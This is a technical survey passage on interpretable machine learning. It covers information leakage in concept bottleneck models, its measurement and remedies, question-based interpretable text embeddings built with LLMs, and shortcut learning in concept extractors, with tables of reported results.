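If the query belongs to X, any method that adjusts weights to reduce errors will tend to raise the weight on the belly score. Relief would do the same, because the score differs more between birds of different species than between birds of the same species. A reader who sees the large weight will conclude that belly color separates X from Y, even though both species have the same belly color.

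Rescaling can have a larger effect than weighting. If every stored bird has a yellow belly and the predicted scores for that concept run from 0.91 to 0.97, dividing by the range stretches the gap between the lowest and highest scores to 1, as large as the difference between a yes and a no. Using logits instead of probabilities also widens the gap. The logits of 0.97 and 0.91 are 3.48 and 2.31, about as far apart as those of 0.76 and 0.5.

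### The first evidence

Two studies from 2021 drew attention to leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues traced it to the flexibility of soft values. They also found that training models to keep their concept scores uncorrelated didn't fully prevent leakage. One score can still encode several concepts, and uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. For example, a number spread evenly between −1 and 1 has no correlation with its square, but it determines the square completely. Mahinpei and colleagues also noted that leaked information can help experts find finer concepts that the vocabulary lacks.

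In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the overall severity grade from the knee X-rays using only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared these models with an oracle, which predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. A model that beats the oracle by a wide margin must be using information other than that value. The table gives the root mean square error, so lower is better.

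| Model | Average over the ten single concepts | Best single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Oracle (true values) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept score predicted the grade almost as well as all ten together, so each score must have contained much more information than its own concept. Independent training performed close to the oracle. Sequential training did slightly better than the oracle on average, perhaps because a small leak can occur even without joint training. If a nearest-neighbor classifier used the jointly trained scores, two knees would count as similar in "bone spurs" largely because they had similar overall grades.

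A year later, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested concepts designed to carry no information about the label, using two artificial datasets with two classes each. A model with soft concept values still classified the data accurately, but with hard values, accuracy fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

Leakage also lets an attacker change a label without changing the explanation. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) slightly altered bird photographs and, for 57.4% of the images, changed the species a model predicted without changing its concept predictions. A neighbor vote on hard values would resist this attack, since the same yes-or-no answers always give the same distances.

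### Measuring it

Makonnen and colleagues estimate $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$ by training two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that predicts it from both the true and predicted concepts. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's.

They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The true concepts depended on some of the input features, and the remaining features leaked into the predicted values. When the true concepts used more of the features, fewer were left to leak, and the estimate fell in nearly every setting. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable estimates. A few estimates were negative, although a true amount of information can't be, which shows how noisy the method can be with little data.

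This measure depends only on the scores, not on the model's final step, so we can also apply it to the coordinates of a neighbor vote. But a vote may not use everything that boosted trees can find.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a different score, based on how well irrelevant concepts predict the label:

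1. Sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on their predicted values.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's to get $\text{gap}_\ell$.
4. Repeat for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$ and average the positive gaps.

$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,0)$$

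The constant $Z$ sets the score's maximum at 1. Debole and colleagues applied the score to a standard concept model trained on true or human labels and to four models trained on labels or scores from vision-language models. They gave all five the same vocabulary on each dataset. Shapes3D contains computer-drawn objects. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and its task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes.

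| Model | Source of concept values for training | Shapes3D | CelebA | Caltech birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | True or human labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Naïve | LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Human labels clearly don't prevent leakage, and the amount from automated labels varies greatly between tasks. Low leakage scores can be misleading. VLG-CBM scored 0.06 on Shapes3D, but its label predictions were close to random, so there was little information to leak. On the birds, the "true" concepts are majority votes that identify the species almost perfectly, so predicted concepts can produce a positive gap only if they identify the species even better. The label-free model predicted the species about as well as the standard model, with an F1 score of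 0.68 against 0.69, although its concepts matched the annotations much less well. Its leakage score of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that its concept scores measure the concepts they are named after.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested their robot models for leakage by replacing the predicted concept scores. When CLIP had labeled the concepts, giving the label-free model the true concept values lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 points over three levels of correction. Replacing the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by a similar amount, even though no answer changed. They concluded that the model had relied on information in the exact scores, and they saw the same drop on two real datasets.

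Part of such a drop may instead occur because a final step trained on moderate scores handles extreme ones badly. Nearest-neighbor voting allows a cleaner test because it needs no retraining. We can round the scores of both the query and all the stored cases, repeat the vote and count how many labels change.

### What hard values cost

Rounding would remove the gap between 0.97 and 0.91, but it would also discard legitimate information. A query at 0.51 and a stored case at 0.49 are nearly the same, but rounding would make them a complete mismatch, while making 0.51 identical to 0.99.

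In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) deliberately left relevant concepts out of the vocabulary and compared models on five datasets. Two of the models in the table pass on only hard values. The autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, and the stochastic model learns which concepts tend to occur together. Like Shapes3D, MPI3D contains images of simple objects labeled by shape.

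| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Caltech birds | Animals with Attributes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, soft values | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Autoregressive, hard values | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Stochastic, hard values | 24.2% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |

The concepts for the simple objects contain little information about shape, so nearly all of the standard model's accuracy on those objects came from leakage, and a model without leakage should lose it. On the birds and animals, where the concepts are informative, hard values lower accuracy by at most about 4 points. All these models have a trained final step, and a neighbor vote could lose more accuracy because hard values produce many ties that a plain vote has no way to break.

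Keeping track of uncertainty across several hard predictions can reduce the accuracy lost by rounding. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes running the extractor repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random, rounding each result and averaging. On artificial data with ambiguous or overlapping groups, this was more accurate than rounding once, and its accuracy stayed near 0.5 when the concepts were uninformative. For a nearest-neighbor classifier, it would be safest to hold a separate vote for each set of hard values and then combine the votes, because averaging the values first would again produce fractions such as 0.97 and 0.91.

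### How hard values can still leak

Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concept values take. Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage from hard values as real but weaker. A hard value can carry at most one bit, and it can leak only by being wrong in a way that depends on the label.

Suppose species X and Y both have yellow bellies, but the extractor outputs "yes" for 98% of X and only 80% of Y. If the two species are equally common, this output carries about 0.07 bits about the species, compared with 1 bit for the soft scores. Ten concepts with errors like these could together carry up to about 0.7 bits.

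When the vocabulary is large, a few concept errors could be enough to identify the class. There are 6,216 ways to choose two wrong answers among 112 concepts, and the bird dataset has only 200 species. An extractor that was 98% accurate on concepts could therefore, in principle, mark every species with its own pair of errors. Independent training does not reward such a code, but systematic errors still occur. If the stored values are also predictions, shared errors count as matches. For example, if an extractor reports boats in every picture of water, those pictures will match on boats even when none are present.

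### Storing the annotations

Independent training did well in the one-concept test. The equivalent for neighbor voting is to store annotations instead of predictions. In the yellow-belly example, both stored birds would then have a value of 1. The query's score is still soft, but at 0.96 it is 0.04 from both birds, so they tie.

This holds in general. Suppose two stored cases differ on concept $i$, with A having it and B not. The query's score $q_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so the concept contributes

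$$w_i\big(|q_i-0|-|q_i-1|\big)=w_i(2q_i-1)$$

to A's lead over B. If A and B agree on the concept, it contributes nothing, whatever $q_i$ is. Leakage in the query's score can still change how much a concept counts, but only for concepts on which the two stored cases really differ according to the annotators. It can never separate two cases with identical annotations.

The disadvantage is that the extractor's consistent errors no longer cancel, which is probably why independent training did so badly on Huy and colleagues' chest X-rays. Incomplete vocabularies reduce accuracy further. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an independently trained model with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts was 47.6% accurate.

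### Minimal bottlenecks

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the way people train concept models. The concept loss requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't require it to contain *only* that concept. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty on everything else in the score. If $z_j$ is the score for concept $j$ and $X$ is the image, the penalty aims to minimize

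$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$$

the information that the score carries about the image once we know the true concept. For yes-or-no concepts, this reduces to something simple. Each score has a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training penalizes the squared distance from the target. Birds of species X and Y both have the target 3 for yellow belly, so the penalty pulls their scores together. A number $\gamma$ sets its strength.

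To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues measured how much information the scores contain about properties outside the vocabulary, beyond what the true concepts contain. They report this as the share of uncertainty about those properties that the scores remove, so 0 means no leakage.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Caltech birds | Animals with Attributes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
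| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Standard concept model | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Minimal, low $\gamma$ | 10.7% | 2.5% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Minimal, high $\gamma$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The penalty worked well on the simple objects but barely helped on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the leakage completely is difficult when images vary a lot. The concept predictions on CIFAR-10 were also only about 85% accurate, and errors that depend on the image can carry information.

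Standard concept models also kept information irrelevant to the label. On Shapes3D, their scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, while the minimal models' scores removed none. A plain neighbor vote using the standard models' scores would count two objects as closer in "color" partly because they face the same way.

The stricter the bottleneck, the more accuracy it cost, while concept accuracy fell by at most about half a point:

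| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Caltech birds | Animals with Attributes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, low $\gamma$ | 92.7% | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Minimal, medium $\gamma$ | 46.0% | 32.2% | 70.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Minimal, high $\gamma$ | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

With a low $\gamma$, the model still predicted shape perfectly on Shapes3D from concepts that barely relate to shape. Its scores revealed little about the properties in the leakage test, but they must still have contained enough information to predict the label. A leakage check should therefore test for the label as well as for a few chosen properties.

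A nearest-neighbor classifier would need a strict version of this remedy. During training, the method adds random noise to each score, which blurs small differences, but a designer would probably compute distances from the noise-free scores. The classifier can then still distinguish two species whose scores differ by only 0.001 if the scores vary even less within each species. Rounding removes such a difference, while the penalty only makes it smaller.

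### The case for leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that useful concept models often need some. The argument has five premises:

1. Vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so the image contains information about the label that the true concepts lack.
2. People rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability.
3. An accurate model therefore has to get information from outside the concepts.
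4. This can be harmless if each concept's representation has two separate parts, one for the concept and one for everything else. A correction should change only the first part. Together, the remaining parts should supply what the vocabulary lacks. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage.
5. No agreed measure shows that such a model is less interpretable. A model without leakage also explains its predictions only partially when the vocabulary is incomplete.

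To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss to training, computed with every predicted concept replaced by its true value. This directly rewards the model for supplying whatever information it needs beyond the true concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that this information stays separate from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it stays separate because networks tend to learn the simpler of two equally good solutions.

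The main experiment used 22 bird concepts and a hybrid model, whose final linear step takes the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed numbers as input. With the new loss, the hybrid was 73.3% accurate, against 47.6% for the independently trained model, and its concept predictions were almost as good as that model's. Correcting concepts raised the hybrid's accuracy further. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and the independent model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent models trained from different random starts (4.45). Without the new loss, the average was only 2.01, and some leaky models hardly benefited from corrections.

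### Does it hold for a readable distance?

The premise about incomplete vocabularies applies fully to neighbor voting, as does the conclusion that accuracy may require information from outside the concepts. The premise about what people will accept is weaker here, because someone who cares mainly about accuracy can already search for neighbors in the embedding. People use named concepts to see how two cases are alike, and a gain in accuracy that makes those similarities misleading undermines that purpose.

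The experiment supports a narrower claim than the argument requires. The two models differ in accuracy by almost 26 points, so they must disagree on at least a quarter of the birds. Comparing the five largest weights can't show what happens in those cases, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. If a distance weighted the hybrid's 522 numbers equally, only about 4% of its terms would have names.

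When leakage enters a distance, it can make the classifier's explanation false. The explanation for choosing X over Y was a yellow belly, but X and Y both have one, so it gives no reason to prefer X. Measures of concept accuracy can't detect this, because 0.97 and 0.91 both count as correct predictions. We can detect it by rounding the scores and checking whether X is still nearer. The hard-valued classifier's explanation is also incomplete, but it shows X and Y as tied instead of giving a false reason for choosing X.

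The yellow-belly score doesn't meet the conditions for benign leakage either, because a single number holds both the concept and the leaked information, and a correction overwrites both. A designer could meet them more closely by splitting each score into its rounded value and a remainder. The query's 0.96 becomes 1 and −0.04, the stored X becomes 1 and −0.03, and the stored Y becomes 1 and −0.09. The distance then has a named part, which is 0 for both stored birds, and an unnamed part, which is 0.01 for X and 0.05 for Y. The classifier still chooses X, but the explanation now shows that both stored birds match the query on every named concept and that the unnamed part determined the choice.

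## Text similarity from yes/no questions

For text, a designer can get hard concept values by asking a large language model (LLM) yes/no questions about each document. Each question becomes one coordinate, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two texts are similar if they share many "yes" answers, and a reader can look up which ones.

### Five questions and three texts

Suppose the vocabulary has five questions, and memory holds two texts:

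| Question | Query: "In a trial, cocoa lowered blood pressure." | Text A: "A study found that running strengthens the heart." | Text B: "I have a bad cold." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about health? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it report research? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it mention food or drink? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it mention exercise? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it give instructions? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers usually compare such lists by cosine similarity. For zeros and ones it reduces to

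$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_q\,n_c}}$$

where $s$ is the number of questions with a "yes" for both texts, and $n_q$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of "yes" answers for each. The query's similarity to A is 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67, and its similarity to B is 1/√(3 × 1) = 0.58, so A is nearer. Counting mismatches would give a tie, because the query differs from each text on two questions. Like Tversky's ratio model, cosine similarity gives no credit for shared "no" answers.

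The similarity splits into equal parts, one for each shared "yes". Health and research each contribute 0.33 to A's total. However, as in the ratio model, the size of these parts depends on the other answers. If A also gave instructions, its similarity would fall to 2/√(3 × 4) = 0.58, the same as B's. A list of shared answers would not explain the drop, because A would still share the same two with the query.

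### QA-Emb

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, developed a method called QA-Emb to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. It works in three steps:

1. Ask GPT-4 for yes/no questions that might be relevant. The researchers used six prompts, some of which drew on neuroscience and others on excerpts from the stories, and got 674 questions.
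2. At each word of a story, answer every question about the ten words before it. Two small language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, did this, and the researchers averaged their answers.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts brain activity from the answers, and drop the questions that add little.

For one listener, 29 questions slightly outperformed an older set of 985 readable features, with an average correlation of 0.122 against 0.118. A follow-up, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, started with 606 questions and got a similar result with 35. A short list can be enough for a narrow task, although these results came from linear models rather than nearest-neighbor votes.

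Benara and colleagues also tried QA-Emb on two tasks that depend on similarity. In the first, they used 2,000 questions, each with a learned weight, to match search queries to documents. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. QA-Emb scored 0.45, while BM25, a standard formula for matching words, scored 0.77. Combining the two gave 0.80.

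In the second, the researchers wanted texts of the same class to be closer together than texts of different classes. They had GPT-4 write 25 questions for each of four datasets, then pick the relevant ones for each dataset from all 100, which left about 26 per dataset on average. Using only the selected questions doubled the gap between the average distance across classes and the average distance within them, from 0.095 to 0.191. A wider gap should help a nearest-neighbor classifier, but the researchers didn't test one.

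### Questions that separate similar texts

Questions that a language model writes from a few examples tend to be too general. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, give the example of whales and dolphins. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes. A question about echolocation rules out sharks and giraffes, though the answer would also be yes for bats.

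Their method, CQG-MBQA, looks for such questions by contrasting groups of texts:

1. Compute an ordinary embedding for each of 6.8 million texts with a model called AnglE, and group the texts into 5,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, show GPT-4o-mini six texts from the cluster, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere. Ask for ten questions whose answer is "yes" for the first six and "no" for all the others.
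3. Test each question on five more texts from the cluster and five from outside it. Its quality is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. A question with five out of five inside and two out of five outside scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
4. Keep at most the four best questions per cluster, and skip any question whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one already chosen.
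5. Train a small network to answer the remaining questions from a text's AnglE embedding.

About 50,000 candidates were reduced to 9,614 questions, all with equal weight, so a topic's weight depends on how many questions about it remain. Sun and colleagues show that two studies of chocolate and blood pressure match separately on "personal health or well-being" and "medical or health professions". The similarity counts much the same thing twice, as with "yellow belly" and "yellow underside". A training collection with many medical texts would produce more medical questions and so give medicine more weight.

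### A hierarchy of questions

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, extend this method to produce both general and specific questions:

1. Divide the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then divide each cluster into five, three times over. This gives four levels, with 40, 200, 1,000 and 4,996 clusters.
2. Write and test ten questions per cluster at every level, much as in CQG-MBQA. Remove near-duplicates, but don't limit each cluster to four questions. This leaves 861 questions at level 2, 3,462 at level 3 and 13,914 at level 4. Level 1 has at most 400, since it has only 40 clusters.
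3. Link each question to a more general one, its parent, on the level above. To do this, turn the questions into statements and use another model to estimate how likely the specific statement is to imply each general one. The likeliest becomes the parent.
4. For each question, have a language model answer it for 100 texts, then train a small network to predict the answers from AnglE embeddings.

A designer can choose one level for computing similarity and a more general level for explaining it.

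### Scores against ordinary embeddings

Oda and colleagues compare these methods on three kinds of task. Semantic similarity tasks measure how well cosine similarities agree with people's ratings of sentence pairs. Clustering tasks measure how well automatically formed groups match known categories. Retrieval tasks measure how close relevant documents are to the top of the first ten search results. Each score is an average over six or seven datasets, with a maximum of 100.

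| Method | Questions | Semantic similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE embedding | None | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI embedding | None | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Hierarchy, level 1 | At most 400 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
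| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt by Oda and colleagues | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| CQG-MBQA, original | 9,614 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Questions written in the style of QA-Emb | 10,654 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| BM25 | None | – | – | 43.2 |

AnglE is the fairest comparison, because the question models compute their answers from its embeddings. At level 4, turning an embedding into answers lowers the score by 6.7 points on semantic similarity, 4.1 on clustering and 24.6 on retrieval. Both ordinary embeddings are several years old, so the gap between the question models and the best current embeddings is probably larger.

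Performance probably drops most on retrieval because retrieval often depends on specific details. The questions describe what the texts in a cluster have in common, but a user may need the one passage that mentions a particular drug or number. On SciFact, where the task is to find evidence for a scientific claim, level 4 scores 25.4 and BM25 scores 68.7. BM25 is also readable because it matches words, so questions are a poor choice for this kind of search.

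The hierarchy's main benefit is shorter lists of questions. Level 3 has a quarter as many questions as level 4 and scores only 0.5 points lower on semantic similarity and 1.1 lower on clustering. In short lists, general questions can also be more useful than specific ones. Oda and colleagues compared each level with a random sample of the same number of questions from deeper levels. When a "yes" required a predicted probability above 0.7, the general questions tended to do better on semantic similarity, because most specific ones got a "no" for almost every text.

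None of these benchmarks uses a neighbor vote. Semantic similarity involves pairs of texts without labels. Retrieval ranks stored texts by similarity to a query, as a nearest-neighbor classifier does, but doesn't then take a vote on a label. Clustering is probably the best guide to how well a vote on topics would work, since both work well only if texts on the same topic are close together. In clustering, Level 4 scores 1.5 points below AnglE on abstracts of medical preprints and 8.9 points below it on newsgroup posts. Researchers could test a vote directly by storing some of these labeled posts and classifying the rest.

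### The cost of asking

Asking a language model every question is expensive for large collections. Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million web passages would take 4.4 billion calls, even with 20 questions per call. These calls would cost \$244,551 with GPT-4o-mini and about \$7.3 million with GPT-4o. The network that imitates the answers reduces the cost to \$41, including \$31 for GPT-4o-mini's answers on the training examples.

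A nearest-neighbor classifier may not need the cheaper network. At the same GPT-4o-mini prices, answering 10,000 questions about a text costs about 2.8 cents. Processing 1,000 labeled texts would cost about \$28, and each query another 3 cents. The delay may matter more than the price, because every query requires 500 calls before the vote can start, although many could run at the same time. With 29 questions, as in the smallest QA-Emb model, two calls would be enough.

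The imitation also makes the answers harder to interpret. The network never processes the question and the text together. It computes each answer from an embedding that nobody can read, so a "yes" is a prediction of what GPT-4o-mini would have answered.

### How reliable the answers are

Sun and colleagues report that the imitating network's answers match GPT-4o-mini's 96% of the time on texts the network wasn't trained on. High agreement is easier to reach here because 88% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were "no". Only 74% of the network's "yes" predictions matched GPT-4o-mini's answers.

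Wrong "yes" answers matter most, because cosine similarity counts only shared "yes" answers as matches. If the errors were independent, both "yes" answers would be correct in only about 55% of matches. But similar texts probably get many of the same wrong answers. These shared errors may leave the similarity score useful but make the list of matches less accurate, as with an extractor that reports a boat in every picture of water. Errors can also hide a real match. In the chocolate example, the network answered "yes" for one study and "no" for the other when asked whether the text discusses the role of food in human health.

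GPT-4o-mini's own answers may be wrong too. Benara and colleagues tested four language models on 54 sets of texts, each with one yes/no question and known answers. The models were fairly accurate on average, but on "Is the input about math research?" they did little better than guessing. Most of the texts whose correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered "yes" to those as well. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But a better model wouldn't help with questions that have no clear answer, such as whether an article is "likely to be used in academic settings".

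A method can perform well on a task even when some of its answers are wrong. Benara and colleagues also trained a small network to reproduce QA-Emb's answers. It matched only 88.5% of them, but the average correlation of its predictions with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction combined many answers, so individual errors had little effect. A neighbor vote over thousands of questions could be similarly robust, but a reader who checks a few of the answers could still find mistakes.

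### Relevant questions instead of answers

One recent method does better by not answering the questions. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,855 questions for medical texts, using a database of standard medical concepts to make them more specific. They built one version that predicts the answers and another that sets a question's coordinate to 1 if the question is among the 256 most relevant to the text. The second version measures relevance by comparing embeddings of the text and the question, and it avoids choosing questions that are too similar to each other. The clusters on which the questions are based and the relevance scores both come from MedEmbed, an ordinary medical embedding model.

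| Method | Semantic similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed embedding | 87.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 |
| QIME, predicted answers | 61.9 | 43.6 | 32.2 |
| QIME, 256 relevant questions | 79.7 | 44.9 | 41.1 |

The version without answers slightly outperforms MedEmbed on clustering and clearly beats the version with answers on the other two tasks. These tests don't use neighbor voting either, and the semantic similarity score comes from only 100 sentence pairs.

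The arithmetic is also simpler. Every text has exactly 256 ones, so cosine similarity is the number of shared questions divided by 256.

But a shared 1 no longer means a shared "yes". Tang and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer patient with chest pain whose scan showed no blocked heart artery. One of the top three questions was whether there was evidence of a bacterial heart infection, which the patient's note doesn't mention. Two patients could match on this question even if one had the infection and doctors had ruled it out in the other. An accurate explanation would say only that both texts relate to heart infections.

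### Hundreds of shared answers

Even correct answers are of little use if there are too many to read. Sun and colleagues count the questions answered "yes" for both texts and call this number the cognitive load. In the example with five questions, the load is 2 for A and 1 for B. On the semantic similarity datasets, it averages 449 for CQG-MBQA and 1,467 for questions written in the style of QA-Emb. At five seconds per question, reading 449 questions would take about 37 minutes, and a vote among three neighbors would produce three such lists.

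Showing only the highest-scoring answers doesn't necessarily help. For the lung cancer patient, Tang and colleagues found that CQG-MBQA's top questions included whether the text discussed medical conditions and whether it avoided promoting extreme diets. Nearly every clinical note would match on both, so those answers don't explain why one patient's note is closer than another's.

Reading only the questions on which two stored texts differ would shorten the list, but this isn't exact with cosine similarity. In the small example, A and B both match the query on health, but this adds 0.33 to A's similarity and 0.58 to B's because B has fewer "yes" answers. Health therefore favors B by 0.24 and research favors A by 0.33, which leaves A ahead by 0.09. The shortcut would be exact for QIME's version with 256 relevant questions, where matches shared by both texts cancel.

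The networks output a probability, and designers can also raise the threshold for "yes", which reduces the number of shared answers. Oda and colleagues found that scores on all three tasks peaked at a threshold of about 0.3 and then gradually fell. They warn that too low a threshold can produce "yes" answers that a person would consider wrong, so the threshold with the best scores may not give the most believable explanations.

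*LDIR* (2025) says that question lists usually need around 10,000 questions, and presents a more compact alternative in which each coordinate is the text's similarity to a reference text. Tang and colleagues tested a version with 500 reference texts, and it scored about as well on semantic similarity as their best version of QIME. However, one of the closest reference texts for the lung cancer patient was a horoscope for people born under the sign of Cancer. An explanation with fewer coordinates isn't easier to follow if the reader has to interpret a passage for each one.

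Oda and colleagues compute similarity from the specific questions in the hierarchy. To shorten the explanation without changing the similarity, they then replace each shared question with its parent and remove repeats. In their example, a search query about low blood pressure and a passage that answers it share four of the specific questions shown, which become two general ones.

This makes the explanation approximate. For many pairs of levels, only a little over two-thirds of the specific questions imply the general ones that replace them, according to the model that checks this. In the blood pressure example, a question about "health or medical conditions" became one about "physical or anatomical concepts", which suits blood pressure but would be misleading for two texts about depression. A designer could avoid this by showing the general questions first and letting readers open each one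 to see the specific answers behind it.

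## Whether the opacity moves into the concept extractor

Named concepts are supposed to make a distance readable. But in most classifiers for images and text, a model that nobody can read supplies the concept values, so the opacity may simply have moved from the distance to the extractor. This argument has three premises:

1. A distance means only what its coordinates mean. If "webbed feet" adds 2 to the distance between two birds, we learn how the birds differ only if that coordinate really measures webbed feet.
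2. The coordinates come from a network that we can't read.
3. A concept's name and its accuracy on test images don't determine what the network responds to.

If all three are true, the user knows the names of the coordinates but not what they measure. The names don't affect the calculation, since a distance over linear concept scores is also a distance on the unnamed embedding. The names help the user only if the extractor responds to the property each name describes.

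### An extractor that responds to water

Suppose in a collection of bird photographs, every bird with webbed feet is on water and every other bird is on land. An extractor that reports "webbed feet" whenever it detects water is right on every test image. Its yes-or-no answers equal the true values, so they contain no leakage.

Someone who reads the explanation may still miss the problem. If the classifier matches a duck on a pond with a stored duck on another pond, the explanation will be that both have webbed feet. Both ducks do have webbed feet, but the classifier matched them because both pictures show water.

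Suppose the query is a male mallard standing on a lawn. The three concepts in the vocabulary are "green head" and "red face", each with weight 1, and "webbed feet", with weight 2. The stored examples are a mallard on a pond and a male pheasant in a field. The pheasant has a green head and a red face but no webbed feet. The extractor detects no water, so it marks "webbed feet" as absent from the query. The query is then at distance 2 from the mallard and 1 from the pheasant, and the classifier labels it a pheasant. Testing did not reveal the problem because no test image showed a duck on land.

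Such shortcuts are hard to avoid with real photographs. A swimming duck's feet are usually out of sight, so an extractor that correctly predicts webbed feet must be relying on something else. People also infer webbed feet once they recognize a duck. But if the extractor predicts webbed feet from the duck's overall look, giving webbed feet as a reason for the label "duck" is circular.

Other concepts in the vocabulary can also act as the shortcut. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, derive a bound on how well an extractor can predict a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose there are $s$ clues, each of them a value of some other concept that the extractor predicts perfectly. Each clue occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the images, and when it occurs, it gives the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Some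 rule based only on these clues then has an error rate of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

If six independent clues each occur in half the images and are right 98% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.5⁶, or about 3.6%. The second term is the chance that none of the clues occurs. This bound is close to the 3% error rate of Koh and colleagues' bird extractor. Real clues overlap, so more than six might be needed, but a vocabulary of 112 concepts contains many.

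### What concept extractors respond to

Early evidence came from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Margeloiu and colleagues made these maps for extractors trained on the Caltech birds dataset. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This also happened with independent training, so the label loss can't be the only cause.

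Two other studies found that different concepts share the same evidence. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), the maps for many concepts highlighted the bird's eye. A user who saw only one of these maps might think the extractor was using the right part of the image. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), all the concepts had very similar maps when the researchers trained a model on chest X-rays with class-level labels.

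Saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept models. A more direct test is to cover part of the image and see whether the concept's score changes. If an extractor scores tail color from the tail itself, covering the tail should change that score much more than covering an unrelated part.

Raman and colleagues ran this test on the Caltech birds and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted probability.

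| Model | Birds, own part covered | Birds, unrelated part covered | COCO, own object covered | COCO, unrelated object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept model | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
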